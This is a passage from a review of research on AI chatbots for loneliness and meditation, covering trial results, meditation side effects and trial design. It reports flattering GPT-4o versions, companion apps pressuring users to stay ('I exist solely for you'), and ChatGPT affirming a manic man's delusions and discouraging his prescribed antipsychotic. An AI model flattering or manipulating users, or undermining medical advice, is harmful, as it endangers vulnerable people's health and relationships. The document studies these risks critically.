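The French experiment is still important evidence because it had a comparison group without AI. De Freitas criticises earlier work on whether AI replaces human company because its two strongest studies, a four-week trial and a year-long survey, lacked one. This difference may also explain why the French experiment found harm where the month-long trials mostly didn't. But loneliness fell slightly and belonging rose among students who used Flourish, which steers people towards contact with others. Open-ended daily chat with a general assistant may have quite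 different effects.

### Taking AI away

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, paid people to stop using AI. They recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and randomly assigned them to give up AI assistants for either fourteen days or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI sites and checked each person's ChatGPT history, which would reveal messages sent from a phone.

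The table compares the fourteen-day group with the one-day group. Each standardised coefficient (β) is the difference between the two groups' changes, in standard deviations of the starting scores. The p-values for the three other social outcomes are corrected for multiple tests.

| Outcome | β | p |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | −0.10 | 0.028 |
| How often people interacted in person | +0.18 | 0.037 |
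| Social support | +0.10 | 0.037 |
| Satisfaction with social interactions | +0.14 | 0.066 |
| Daily time spent working | −0.05 | 0.576 |

Giving up AI had no significant effect on mood or general wellbeing. The drop in loneliness had an effect size of 0.10, about half of what researchers conventionally call a small effect. This result was only just significant, and Zhao and colleagues had planned the study to detect effects of at least 0.3, so it needs replication.

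The increase in social contact is more convincing, partly because it also appeared in short daily surveys. People without AI reported interacting with more people each day, and the gap between the groups widened over the two weeks. Some described asking relatives for recipes or brainstorming with colleagues when they would normally have asked ChatGPT. Others said they had more free time or fewer distractions. But 42% of the written comments described little or no change in social life, and 9% described a negative or mixed change.

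Two weeks after the study, the fourteen-day group was still less lonely (β = −0.16), for reasons that are unclear. People in that group said they were using AI less than before, but usage records from 326 participants showed no significant difference between the groups. People in the fourteen-day group may have kept up new social habits, come to think of themselves as people who had cut down on AI and felt better for it, or both.

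Dropout and pay are further reasons for caution. Over the two weeks, 26% of the one-day group dropped out, compared with 14% of the fourteen-day group. The researchers paid people $80 for completing fourteen days without AI and only $5.71 for completing one day, which may have caused the difference. They got similar estimates when they reweighted the data to account for dropout. But participants knew they were going without ChatGPT, and those who expected to socialize more as a result may have reported that they did.

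The study is only indirect evidence about wellbeing programs. Most participants (84%) said they used ChatGPT most often for productivity. Only 3.2% of the collected conversations were about relationships or personal reflection, and a fifth of participants had never used AI for social purposes. The lost contact was therefore probably mostly small exchanges, such as asking a colleague for an opinion. A chatbot that leads a breathing exercise at bedtime doesn't replace many such exchanges.

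The study suggests that people can start asking ChatGPT for help instead of their friends without becoming attached to it. The loneliness benefit of losing access was larger for people who had used ChatGPT for longer, but not for people who used it more each day. If AI simply used up hours that people would otherwise spend together, the heaviest users should have benefited most. Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI gradually becomes part of people's routines, so long-term users have more habits to change when they lose it.

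### Flattering AI and satisfaction with people

An AI might also make people less satisfied with their friends without reducing the time they spend together. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) looked for this effect in AI that flatters its users, in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*. They recruited 1,400 US adults for a three-week study and analysed data from 1,364.

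The researchers randomly assigned people to one of three versions of GPT-4o or to no AI. The flattering version agreed with users, the neutral version offered several perspectives without taking sides, and the challenging version questioned users' reasoning. People in the AI groups had twelve conversations about personal matters. The researchers chose topics in which the user was considering something unwise, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, because flattery is most likely to matter there, so its effect on everyday conversations may be smaller.

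People who used the flattering AI rated their satisfaction with real-life social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those who used the neutral AI (d = 0.20). They didn't spend significantly less time with other people. By the end, they were only slightly more inclined to seek personal advice from friends and family than from the AI, a preference 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale than that of people who used the neutral AI (d = 0.19).

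Ibrahim and colleagues think that effortless understanding from an AI raises the standard by which people judge their friends. People who used the neutral AI felt 0.56 points less understood by it than by the people in their lives, while the gap for the flattering AI was 0.13 points. This gap statistically accounted for 41% of the difference in satisfaction. This evidence is suggestive, but the researchers randomised the AI's behaviour rather than how understood people felt, so something else about flattery could be responsible.

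A separate experiment with 592 people fits their explanation. After one conversation about a personal problem, people who had talked to the flattering AI expected that getting a friend, partner or relative to understand it would take more effort (d = 0.18). They also felt more strongly that they had already talked about it enough (d = 0.26). Someone who feels that way may never raise the problem with a friend, which would be a small case of displacement, but the feeling could also mean that the conversation helped.

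The researchers tested another 1,099 people to see whether a flattering AI turns users against their friends by taking the user's side in quarrels. One flattering conversation didn't make people blame the other person more, though repeated conversations might. Guyot (2026), in *Près de 15% des conversations avec ChatGPT portent sur des conseils*, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledge that their assistants can inflame tensions with advice that is too categorical.

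The result on satisfaction has two weaknesses. First, the researchers registered it in advance as exploratory, so it carries less weight than their main outcomes. One of those, how understood people felt by other humans, didn't differ significantly between the flattering and neutral groups. Second, the researchers tracked social satisfaction during the three weeks, but the people without AI filled in only the first and last surveys. Without their answers for comparison, the difference between 5.51 and 5.70 can't show whether flattering AI made people less satisfied or neutral AI made them more satisfied.

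The neutral AI also differed from an ordinary assistant. Language models tend to flatter by default, so the researchers used a second model call to remove validating phrases from its replies. Most people may not want the neutral version. When 500 people tried all three versions, 54.6% chose to continue with the flattering one. They were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice, but they were more likely to say it understood them best.

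### A year with AI companions

Social lives may take longer than a few weeks to change. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, an app for chatting with fictional characters, simulated partners and other personas. About a year later, 439 of them answered a second survey.

At that point, people who used the chatbots more intensively spent less time with other people in person, by 0.17 standard deviations for each standard deviation of intensity. People who spent less time with others also had lower wellbeing. The pattern was similar for those who used chatbots for companionship or told the chatbots more about themselves.

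Zhang and colleagues interpret this as displacement, but their data fit other explanations equally well. Using chatbots may have reduced the time people spent with friends, or people whose friends had moved away may have turned to chatbots. An illness could also have reduced a person's social life and given them more time to use chatbots. The two surveys, a year apart, can't distinguish between these explanations because the researchers asked about in-person contact only in the second, when they also measured current chatbot use and wellbeing.

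Even if chatbot use does lower wellbeing by reducing contact with other people, the estimated effect is tiny. A person one standard deviation above average in chatbot use would have wellbeing about 0.02 standard deviations lower as a result, which is less than a fifth of a point on a scale with a standard deviation of 8 points. The wellbeing measure also overlaps with the supposed cause, since three of its six questions concern loneliness, belonging and social support.

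The study also lost 743 participants, most of whom had left the website through which the researchers recruited them. People who had used chatbots most intensively at the start were less likely to return, so the study lost many of the people most relevant to its question. The researchers adjusted for known differences between those who returned and those who didn't, but couldn't adjust for unmeasured ones.

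*How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* provides better evidence about timing, because Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn asked participants about both loneliness and chatbot use every four months for a year. Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, reports that between 26% and 30% of participants at each survey had used chatbots socially, for example for company or advice on life decisions.

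Chatbot use predicted later isolation, measured by a single question, but people who felt more isolated also used chatbots more four months later. On the broader measure of social connection, feeling disconnected predicted later chatbot use, but not the reverse. The evidence that loneliness leads to chatbot use is therefore somewhat stronger than the evidence that chatbot use leads to loneliness.

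Folk told 404 Media that both effects on the single question were small and about equal. He cautioned against calling them a spiral, since other changes in people's lives could have caused both. The surveys asked about one obvious candidate, break-ups. People felt less connected after a break-up but didn't use chatbots more. This is slight evidence against break-ups as the cause, but many other explanations remain.

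Some companion apps may compete with friends in another way, by appearing to need care. De Freitas describes an audit of five companion platforms, all of which used emotional pressure when people tried to leave a conversation. One chatbot wrote, "I exist solely for you, remember?" De Freitas suggests that people may give the AI some of the care they would otherwise give friends and family. This is still a hypothesis. Li's students showed little empathy towards Sam, which doesn't support it, but Sam acted as a supportive friend and didn't plead with them to stay.

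### Short-term relief and people with no one to talk to

There is good evidence that chatbots can relieve loneliness for a short time. In an experiment reported in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024), talking to an AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching YouTube videos. People tended to underestimate how much it would help. In a further study, talking to a chatbot for 15 minutes a day consistently reduced participants' loneliness over a week.

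Knowledge at Wharton reports that a helpful, friendly and empathic version of the chatbot reduced loneliness the most. A helpful but unemotional version had a small effect, and a deliberately useless one had none. Feeling heard explained more of the benefit than how competently the chatbot kept up the conversation.

These results are compatible with Li's. De Freitas and colleagues measured loneliness around each conversation, and De Freitas later noted that the benefits didn't accumulate across sessions. Li measured what remained after two weeks. Even if talking to a stranger for 15 minutes relieves loneliness no more than talking to a chatbot, the stranger may become a friend within two weeks.

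Temporary relief is still worth having, especially for someone with no better option. De Freitas and colleagues point out that chatbots are cheap and can reach people who live in remote areas or can't easily leave home, while programs that rely on human helpers are hard to expand. In *The human advantage we're not leveraging*, Fisher responds to Li's study by arguing that humans make better companions only if somebody asks them to show up. Li's students had someone to text because the researchers found them a partner. For an older person whose friends have died, the realistic alternative to a chatbot may be an evening alone, in which case the chatbot would displace little human contact.

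The argument is plausible, but hardly anyone has tested it on the people it concerns. Osmonbekov mentions a pilot program in New York in which nearly 1,000 older adults talked to an AI chatbot and loneliness declined, but describes no comparison group. By contrast, Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) describes research in which people with small social networks who sought emotional support from AI companions had lower wellbeing, though they may have sought support because they were already unhappy. Fréget and colleagues planned a much better test, checking whether their results differed between lonelier and less lonely people, but their abstract doesn't include the outcome.

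Human company may also be easier to provide than the argument assumes. De Freitas and colleagues cite a four-week program in which trained callers phoned people two to five times a week for about ten minutes, and loneliness fell. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Dunn, who also worked on Li's study, compares chatbots to chips and says that a starving person with nothing else should eat them. She worries that chatbots will replace better forms of company, and she considers it unknown whether they help severely lonely people.

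Dunn and colleagues asked people to think of a difficult conversation they needed to have. Half prepared for it with an AI, and the other half used an AI for something unrelated. Those who had prepared were more likely to have the conversation. The AI's tendency to be positive and supportive didn't affect how they rated the real conversation, even when that conversation went differently from the rehearsal.

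## Unpleasant effects of meditation, and practice without a teacher

Meditation has side effects no matter who or what guides it. These are separate from the attachment and reduced contact with friends that the AI may cause. Some people become anxious, relive a painful memory or feel cut off from the world. Researchers call these adverse experiences, a term that covers anything unpleasant or harmful during or after practice, whether or not meditation caused it. People who meditate with an app or a chatbot usually have no teacher to turn to when this happens.

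### A few minutes of meditation or a few minutes online

Simonsson, Jiwani and colleagues (2026), in *Adverse Experiences in Brief Meditation Practices*, randomly assigned 5,049 US and UK adults to listen to a mindfulness, self-compassion or gratitude recording, or to use the internet as they normally would. Half of each group did this for five minutes and half for ten. The sample was representative of both countries in age, sex and ethnicity. The recordings came from the Healthy Minds Program, a meditation app, and involved no AI.

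Afterwards, the researchers asked people whether they had a distressing experience during the task. They also counted everyone whose negative mood rose by at least 0.24 standard deviations. The percentages below are calculated from the published totals and odds ratios.

| | Meditation | Internet as usual | Odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had a distressing experience | 4.2% | 4.0% | 1.05 (0.76 to 1.47) |
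| Negative mood rose | 6.3% | 9.6% | 0.63 (0.50 to 0.80) |

Without the internet group, it would be natural to conclude that a short meditation distresses about 4% of people. But almost as many people became distressed without meditating. The best estimate of what meditation added is the difference between the groups:

4.2% − 4.0% = 0.2 percentage points

That is one extra person in 500, which could easily be chance. The confidence interval runs from about one fewer distressed person in 100 to about two more. The three kinds of meditation did not differ significantly on either measure.

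Browsing the internet isn't a neutral comparison, though, because some people may have read upsetting news. Nobody recorded what they looked at. The trial therefore shows that a short meditation is about as distressing as ordinary browsing, but not how it compares with sitting quietly.

It also can't show how bad the experiences were or how long they lasted. Someone who felt a moment's sadness and someone who had a panic attack could both have answered yes. The threshold for worse mood was low too, since a one-point rise in one of the five negative emotions on the short mood questionnaire was probably enough.

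About 4.8% of people in the ten-minute sessions had a distressing experience, compared with 3.4% in the five-minute sessions. These figures include both the people who meditated and those who browsed the internet, and the effect of length did not differ significantly between the two groups. Simonsson and colleagues suggest that a higher dose of meditation may cause more distress, but ten minutes of either activity may just leave more time for an upsetting thought.

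People who were already anxious, depressed or in a bad mood were more likely to report distress, as were transgender people, Black people and people who had experienced discrimination. Given one person who became distressed and one who didn't, the researchers' statistical model would pick out the distressed one about 73% of the time. This is not accurate enough for screening, because distress was so rare that most people the model flagged would not have become distressed. The model also covered the internet users, so it partly predicts who gets distressed in general, rather than by meditation.

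### Effects of longer practice

Goldberg, Lam and colleagues surveyed 434 US adults who had meditated at least once (*Prevalence of meditation-related adverse effects in a population-based sample*, 2021). The table shows the problems that respondents most often attributed to meditation.

| Problem | Ever | For a month or longer |
|---|---|---|
| Anxiety | 27.0% | 2.8% |
| Reliving past trauma | 25.8% | 3.2% |
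| Emotional sensitivity | 22.8% | 3.0% |
| Feeling disconnected from everything | 19.6% | 3.5% |
| Difficulty sleeping | 19.4% | 4.6% |
| Feeling distant from other people | 18.0% | 3.2% |

Most of these problems passed within a week. About 11% of people said bad experiences had impaired their ability to function at some point, but only five people (1.2%) said this lasted a month or longer. Of those who reported challenging or distressing experiences, 88% were still glad they had meditated.

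Rates were higher when researchers interviewed people in depth after an eight-week course. Britton, Lindahl and colleagues (2021), in *Defining and Measuring Meditation-Related Adverse Effects in Mindfulness-Based Programs*, had an independent assessor ask 96 people about 44 possible experiences. According to Brown University's *Making mindfulness meditation more helpful* (2021), 58% had at least one adverse effect, 37% had one that interfered with their lives, and 6% had impairments lasting more than a month. Feeling detached tended to predict more serious and lasting impairment, although it was not always unpleasant and could be a relief to very anxious people.

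These people had signed up because of anxiety, depression or stress, so some of them would have had bad weeks anyway, and the study had no control group. Goldberg and colleagues describe a study in which 2,311 people took a similar eight-week course and 3.6% to 4.4% went from ordinary to clinical levels of distress. The rate among people on a waitlist was similar or higher.

Intensive practice can have much worse effects. *Doing no harm in mindfulness-based programs* describes interviews with 60 Western Buddhists who had difficulties related to meditation. Most had moderate to severe impairment, and 17% reported suicidality. For 72%, the difficulties began during or shortly after a retreat. The researchers recruited only people with difficulties, so the interviews can't be used to estimate how common these problems are among meditators. Retreats are also much more intensive than a ten-minute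 session with an app.

### Why the estimates vary so much

The wording of the question can more than double the share of meditators who report unpleasant effects. In *Incidence and Predictors of Meditation-Related Unusual Experiences and Adverse Effects*, Van Dam, Targett and colleagues (2025) asked the same 886 US meditators in several ways. When asked about "challenging/difficult/distressing" experiences in general, 31.4% reported one, but 78.3% ticked at least one item on a checklist of specific problems. Only 9.1% reported impaired functioning.

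People often don't mention problems unless someone asks about them specifically and in private. They may be ashamed or not want to disappoint the teacher. In the study by Britton and colleagues, asking a general question about bad experiences underestimated the true rate by 70%. In *Feasibility of a Virtual Mindfulness-Based Stress Reduction Intervention*, people with chronic pain recorded 26 adverse events in their journals, including a flashback, but reported none when asked about difficulties as a group at each session.

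This helps explain why controlled studies can look reassuring. Farias, Maraldi and colleagues (2020), in *Adverse events in meditation practices and meditation-based therapies*, found an adverse event rate of 3.7% in experiments and 33.2% in surveys and other observational studies. Regulations require researchers running clinical trials to report serious events such as hospital admissions, but not less serious ones such as a week of nightmares, so a low rate may mean only that researchers didn't ask about them.

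Specific questions can also pick up problems that meditation didn't cause. In *Adverse or therapeutic?*, 29 of 58 people with bipolar disorder reported adverse effects of a mindfulness course. After interviewing them, the researchers removed seven of them from the count, including one whose pain came from a broken leg. Researchers find more bad experiences when they ask specific questions, but they need a control group to show how many of those meditation caused.

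### Meditating with an app and no teacher

The best figures for solitary practice come from two trials of the full Healthy Minds Program. Beloborodova, Smith and colleagues surveyed 315 distressed students after two weeks and 396 distressed adults after four weeks (*Prevalence and Predictors of Self-Reported Adverse Experiences in Digital Meditation Training*, 2026). Humin, which provides the app, is one of the institutions behind the paper.

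| | Students | Adults |
|---|---|---|
| Reported adverse experiences on a general question | 27.9% | 10.1% |
| Ticked at least one specific problem | 65.4% | 41.9% |
| Had some impairment | 6.7% | About 3% |
| Had impairment for more than a week | 3 people | 1 person |

The general question for adults covered only "distressing" experiences, while the students' version included "challenging" and "difficult" ones, which may explain part of the gap. People didn't always find the problems they ticked unwelcome. For example, adults who became more sensitive to sound mostly rated this as positive.

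Beloborodova and colleagues also compared people who had used the guided meditations with 47 adults who had done only the lessons or a five-minute introduction. The two groups attributed problems to the app at about the same rate, and the researchers conclude that meditation probably didn't cause them. This is evidence that people can blame meditation for troubles they would have had anyway. But people chose whether to meditate, and some may have stopped because it upset them. With only 47 people in one group, the comparison could also easily miss a difference of 15 percentage points.

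The paper cites stronger evidence from three randomised trials of digital meditation. In all three, depression and anxiety worsened less often among people assigned to meditate than among those on a waitlist. So on average, digital programs seem to prevent more distress than they cause, though they may still harm some people.

It's less clear whether the lack of a teacher makes unpleasant effects worse. In the survey by Goldberg and colleagues, people who had first learned to meditate from an app were more likely to report impairment. But there were only 17 of them, and the published correlation implies that about six reported it. Having ever used an app made no difference. *Unwanted effects* (Cebolla, Demarzo and colleagues, 2017) found that people reported more problems from practising alone than in a group, but they may also have practised alone more.

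*A Three-Armed Randomized Controlled Trial* tested the question more directly by comparing students who used an online mindfulness program unguided with students who could ask for guidance. Side effects occurred in 12 of 64 people in the unguided group (18.7%) and 10 of 71 in the other (14.1%). The difference was not significant, but the groups were small, and guidance on request provides less help than a teacher in the room.

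Many people manage unpleasant effects by themselves. When Beloborodova and colleagues asked students what had helped, some said they had paused until they felt ready, returned to the breath or tried another exercise. Others had talked to friends or a therapist.

### What a teacher can do that a chatbot can't

If someone in a meditation class begins to relive a car accident, a good teacher may notice that they look frozen or are breathing fast, and quietly suggest that they open their eyes, feel their feet on the floor or listen to sounds in the room. The teacher may also end the practice early. Afterwards, the teacher can talk with the person in private, recommend shorter sessions or a different exercise, check in before the next class and help them find a clinician if necessary. Not every teacher does this. Willoughby Britton, who led the interview study and teaches mindfulness herself,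 warns that enthusiasm can keep teachers from noticing harm.

Noticing trouble is the hardest part for a chatbot. A text chatbot can't detect distress while a person meditates with closed eyes, only once they return to the screen and type. A voice assistant could listen for crying or rapid breathing, and a robot with a camera could also look for signs of fear, but only if developers build and test these abilities. Body sensors might help, but they might also make things worse. For example, the stress-sensing system by Bennardo and colleagues would respond to stress with more meditation, even if meditation were the cause.

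Detachment, clinically called dissociation, is especially easy to miss because the person may look calm and type that they feel fine. Meditation teachers often encourage people to accept whatever they experience, and a chatbot trained on meditation scripts would probably do the same. Britton says this approach doesn't work for dissociation.

Chatbots are better at changing the practice once the user reports a problem. A language model can immediately switch the focus from the breath to sounds, shorten the session or suggest stopping, but only if the user can reply during the session. MindfulAgents writes the whole script before playing it, so a user can switch it off but can't report a problem halfway through. The ChatGPT exercise in the planned Singapore trial gives instructions a minute at a time, so users could report problems as they arise.

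A chatbot might be better than some teachers at following up. Brown University reports that people answer more honestly when someone other than the teacher asks specific questions in private. A chatbot could go through a short checklist after each session and again the next morning. But a user who has had a frightening experience may delete the app, and a chatbot can't visit them. Kai, the chatbot for Israeli students, partly solves this problem by having clinicians who can contact users.

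Sometimes the right advice is to stop meditating. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Does Meditation Come With Side Effects?*, the researcher Nicholas Van Dam says that distress that disrupts daily life is a warning sign and that meditation may not suit the person. An app that sends reminders to everyone who misses a session could encourage such a person to continue when it would be better to stop.

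### No rate for AI-guided meditation

The main results of the AI meditation trials don't include a rate of adverse experiences. Wu and colleagues present their expert templates as a way to prevent harmful guidance, but their questionnaires weren't designed to count adverse experiences. Average anxiety could stay the same while a few people became much more anxious. The researchers measured anxiety before and after, so they could at least count how many people got worse in each group.

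Small trials can't rule out uncommon harms. Even if Wu and colleagues had asked all 29 MindfulAgents users about lasting impairment and none had reported any, the true rate could still be as high as about 10%. The results for fixed recordings are somewhat reassuring, since the sessions are of similar length. But fixed recordings don't include personal details, such as an argument the user had that morning, which might make a session more helpful, more upsetting or both.

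### Chatbots and spiritual delusions

The most worrying reports concern chatbots that treat a psychiatric emergency as spiritual progress. Shah and Morrin (2026), in *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, describe a man in his 30s with no psychiatric history who became manic after taking psilocybin, ketamine and cocaine. He slept about five hours in six nights and talked at length with ChatGPT about his "spiritual awakening". In the transcript, ChatGPT gave some sensible advice, such as to get enough sleep and not to quit his job without a plan. But when he asked what mania was, it replied, "You're not broken. You're expanding". It also discouraged him from taking the antipsychotic his doctors had prescribed, which he refused at first. He recovered over several weeks, during which his care plan banned him from using ChatGPT.

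Shah and Morrin think the drugs were the more likely cause and call any contribution from ChatGPT speculative. The transcript is still good evidence that a chatbot can affirm delusions and contradict medical advice. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, propose that the danger arises when vulnerable users talk to chatbots that flatter or make things up. This could matter for meditation, which can produce strange experiences that a frightened user may ask the chatbot to explain.

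Case reports can't show how often this happens, because nobody knows how many similar conversations ended harmlessly or went unreported. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* includes seven articles on "AI psychosis", of which six were conceptual and one tested chatbots on simulated users. OpenAI has estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or about 560,000 people, show signs of psychosis or mania. Many of them would presumably have been ill without ChatGPT, so the estimate doesn't measure how often ChatGPT causes harm.

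## How far the trial designs support the claims

Most of these trials support the modest claim that people who used a program felt somewhat better afterwards than people who didn't. Few can show that the AI was responsible, and few counted the people who got worse. The table compares eleven of the trials. Where it gives two percentages for people lost, the first is for the group that used the AI (or, in the study of giving up AI, the group that gave it up for longer).

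| Study | People | Compared with | Length, then follow-up | Lost or left out | Company ties | Harms counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues (Vincent) | 67, mostly students | Another version of Vincent | 2 weeks, none | 3 people | None known | None known |
| Wu and colleagues (MindfulAgents) | 91 adults | Fixed AI-written scripts | 2 weeks, none | 32% | Two authors with addresses at a meditation company | No |
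| Robinson and colleagues (Pepper) | 230, mostly students | Small talk with Pepper | 10 minutes, none | 9 people | None known | None known |
| Cachia and colleagues (Flourish) | 486 students | Waitlist | 6 weeks, none | 26% and 30% | Two employees and a shareholder | No |
| Tong and colleagues (Boon) | 285 adults | Waitlist | 10 days, then 10 more | 27% and 9% | None known | None known |
| Kuta and colleagues (ChatMind) | 147 adults | ChatGPT, or surveys only | 3 weeks, none | 37% | Some participants came from a sister app | Safety incidents |
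| Shoshani and colleagues (Kai) | 995 distressed students | Group therapy, or waitlist | 12 weeks, then 3 months | 36% at follow-up | Lead author works for the maker | None known |
| Shi and colleagues (listening) | 944 adults | Untrained human listeners | 5 minutes, none | 11% and 23% | None known | None known |
| Kirk and colleagues (warm AI) | 2,028 adults | Colder AI | 4 weeks, none | About 10% | None known | Attachment, signs of dependence |
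| Zhao and colleagues (giving up AI) | 625 ChatGPT users | One day without AI | 2 weeks, then 2 more | 14% and 26% | None known | Loneliness, problematic use |
| Simonsson and colleagues (recordings) | 5,049 adults | Internet as usual | 5 or 10 minutes, none | Under 3% | Recordings from a meditation app | Distress, worse mood |

Only the Kai trial followed people for more than two weeks after the program ended. Counting harms in the other trials would have taken very little work, since Simonsson and colleagues got their main figure from a single question about distress.

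### Waitlists and stronger comparisons

A program tends to look better when compared with a waitlist than with another activity, because people on a waitlist don't get the attention, routine and reason to hope that a program provides. Cachia and colleagues accept that some of Flourish's effects may have come from students feeling supported or guessing what the researchers hoped to find.

Several studies in the review by Vannoy and colleagues used stronger comparisons. In the largest, 2,936 Americans either talked to one of four wellbeing chatbots, on themes such as gratitude or meaning in life, or were in a neutral control group. All four chatbots improved mood, life satisfaction and sense of meaning in the short term. Vannoy and colleagues don't say what the control group did, so it's hard to tell how much of the benefit came from the themes and how much from having a conversation. In another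 study, talking to an AI raised wellbeing more than writing about similar topics in a journal.

The AI's advantage disappeared when the comparison group did the same exercise without it. In two small experiments on gratitude and self-affirmation, people felt about the same afterwards with or without a chatbot's help. The experiments did not measure how people felt beforehand or include a neutral group, so they cannot show whether both versions worked or neither did.

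A study of learning shows why the choice of control matters. Students who used AI for an assignment and for structured reflection became more confident and did better in an exam two weeks later. In a replication, students who reflected with an ordinary survey did about as well, so the reflection may have helped both groups and the AI may have added little.

Active controls can also make a program look weaker than it is if the control activity is itself helpful. For example, small talk with Pepper may have relaxed people, in which case the breathing exercise did more good than the measured difference between the groups.

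### Expectation and self-report

People who get a new wellbeing app usually expect it to help, which pushes measured benefits up. A language model may raise expectations more than a simple app does because it seems to understand the user.

Taking part in a study can also affect how participants feel. De Freitas and colleagues suggest that participants in their week-long study of AI companions may have found the daily check-ins caring and supportive. If so, an improvement over the week could partly reflect the researchers' attention. A comparison group that receives the same check-ins controls for this.

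When trials rely on self-report, participants may give the answers they think researchers want, which usually makes a program look better. Careless or inconsistent answers can also add noise, which makes a real effect harder to detect.

Zhao and colleagues could check self-reports of AI use against usage records. Two weeks after the study, their groups differed by 0.43 standard deviations in self-reported use, but by only 0.11 in recorded time and 0.04 in recorded messages. The records covered fewer people, so this mismatch doesn't prove that the self-reports were wrong, but it is a good reason for caution. Most of the wellbeing trials have no comparable check on their self-reports.

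### Dropout and healthy volunteers

Dropout usually makes a program look better than it is, and it distorts the results most when it differs between groups, as in the Boon trial. In the Flourish trial, similar shares of the app group (74%) and the waitlist group (70%) completed the last survey, but different kinds of people may have left each group. Some students may have found the app tedious, while others may have lost interest waiting for it. About 15% of the students completed only one of the four surveys.

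About four in five of the Flourish students at the two universities were women, and many of the students in the trial came from psychology courses, where they may already have heard of exercises such as listing three good things. Trials of healthy students may underestimate what a program could do for people with more severe symptoms. They may also underestimate harm, because they don't include the people most likely to react badly.

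### Developers and old models

Company involvement tends to push results in the company's favour, even when the researchers are honest. Researchers who believe in a product may choose an easy comparison, measure many outcomes and report mostly the ones that improved. Open data and outside data collection, as in the Flourish trial, reduce this risk.

The company has since started a larger trial. The registry entry, Flourish Science's *A Multi-Institutional Longitudinal Randomized Controlled Trial of Student Well-Being*, lists a target of 2,500 students and a start date of September 2025. One group is on a waitlist, one gets the app, and one gets the app and a human "buddy" or friend. If the groups are equal in size, the trial should reliably detect a difference of about 0.14 standard deviations between any two, so it could confirm quite small benefits. It can't show whether Flourish works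 better than ChatGPT. The buddy group may be the most interesting, since it tests whether human company adds anything to the app.

Models also change faster than researchers publish. When the Flourish paper came out in 2026, better models than GPT-4o were already available. Nobody can say in advance which way this biases the results, because newer models may be better coaches but may also encourage more attachment. Kirk and colleagues found that relationship-seeking in 100 models rose by 0.95 points a year, on a scale from 1 to 10, between 2023 and 2025. Message length also varies between models. When Shi and colleagues gave GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.6 the same listening task, GPT-4o's messages averaged 47 words and Claude's averaged 66.

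### Correcting the Flourish results for multiple tests

Someone who tests eight outcomes has a fair chance of finding at least one "significant" result even if the program does nothing. The Benjamini-Hochberg correction deals with this by limiting the false-discovery rate, which is the expected share of false positives among the results that count as significant. It works like this:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
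2. Give each one a limit of (rank ÷ number of tests) × the chosen rate.
3. Find the last p-value that is at or below its limit. It passes, and so does every smaller one.

The next table applies the correction to the eight main Flourish results. The calculation uses the published p-values and doesn't appear in the paper.

| Rank | Outcome | p | Limit at 5% | Limit at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Positive affect | 0.020 | 0.006 | 0.013 |
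| 2 | Flourishing | 0.030 | 0.013 | 0.025 |
| 3 | Belonging | 0.032 | 0.019 | 0.038 |
| 4 | Resilience | 0.036 | 0.025 | 0.050 |
| 5 | Mindfulness | 0.037 | 0.031 | 0.063 |
| 6 | Loneliness | 0.040 | 0.038 | 0.075 |
| 7 | Closeness to the university | 0.072 | 0.044 | 0.088 |
| 8 | Negative affect | 0.933 | 0.050 | 0.100 |

None of the results passes at a false discovery rate of 5%. Seven pass at 10%, because the seventh-smallest p-value is below its limit and every result with a smaller p-value then passes too. A reader who accepts a 10% rate can reasonably believe that most of the seven benefits are real, but can't tell which ones.

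The answer depends heavily on which tests belong to the same family, meaning the set that the correction covers:

- **Without negative affect:** Six of the remaining seven results pass at 5%.
- **With depression, anxiety, stress and academic confidence added:** None of the twelve passes at 5%, and six pass at 10%.
- **With emotional, social and overall wellbeing as three separate families:** Positive affect, resilience, mindfulness and flourishing pass at 5%, but none of the social outcomes does.

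The p-values in the paper's text also differ slightly from those in its table. With the text's values, no result passes at the 5% level, even if negative affect is left out.

Researchers need to choose the family of tests before they see the data, so the preregistration is the place to check for it. The paper links to a preregistration but doesn't define a family. An earlier registry entry, Flourish Science's *Longitudinal Well-Being Study* (2024), lists the Flourishing Scale as its only primary outcome. If that was also this trial's plan, the flourishing result (p = 0.030) needed no correction. But the entry describes a study of 200 people and may well concern a different trial.

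### What small trials can detect

A simple formula gives the smallest effect that a trial with two equal groups has an 80% chance of detecting:

d ≈ 2.8 × √(2 / number of people in each group)

The 2.8 is 1.96, for the usual significance threshold, plus 0.84, for the 80% chance. The table applies the formula to three totals from this field, and its last column gives the smallest measured effect that would count as significant. These calculations are also new and assume equal groups.

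| Total | Example | Reliably detectable d | Smallest significant d |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 | The Cambridge team's first workplace robot study | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| 62 | MindfulAgents | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| 486 | Flourish | 0.25 | 0.18 |

The last column shows why small trials exaggerate effects. Suppose the true effect is 0.15, the average wellbeing advantage of digital programs over active controls in Gordon and colleagues' analysis. A trial with 62 people would most likely find no significant benefit. If it did find one, its estimate would be at least 0.5, more than three times the true effect. The problem is worse because journals and reporters are more likely to notice trials that found a benefit.

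The formula is only a guide. If scores before and after have a correlation of 0.6, adjusting for people's starting scores reduces the smallest detectable effect by a fifth. Dropout increases it, from 0.25 to 0.30 when only the roughly 350 students who completed the last Flourish survey are counted.

Group teaching also reduces the information in a sample, because classmates share the same good and bad sessions and their scores tend to move together. *Dynamic Bayesian Network Modelling of User Affect and Perceptions* (2021) reports that the nine people who learned through a robot in the study by Bodala and colleagues met as one group of four and one of five. Their scores therefore provide less information than those of nine people taught separately.

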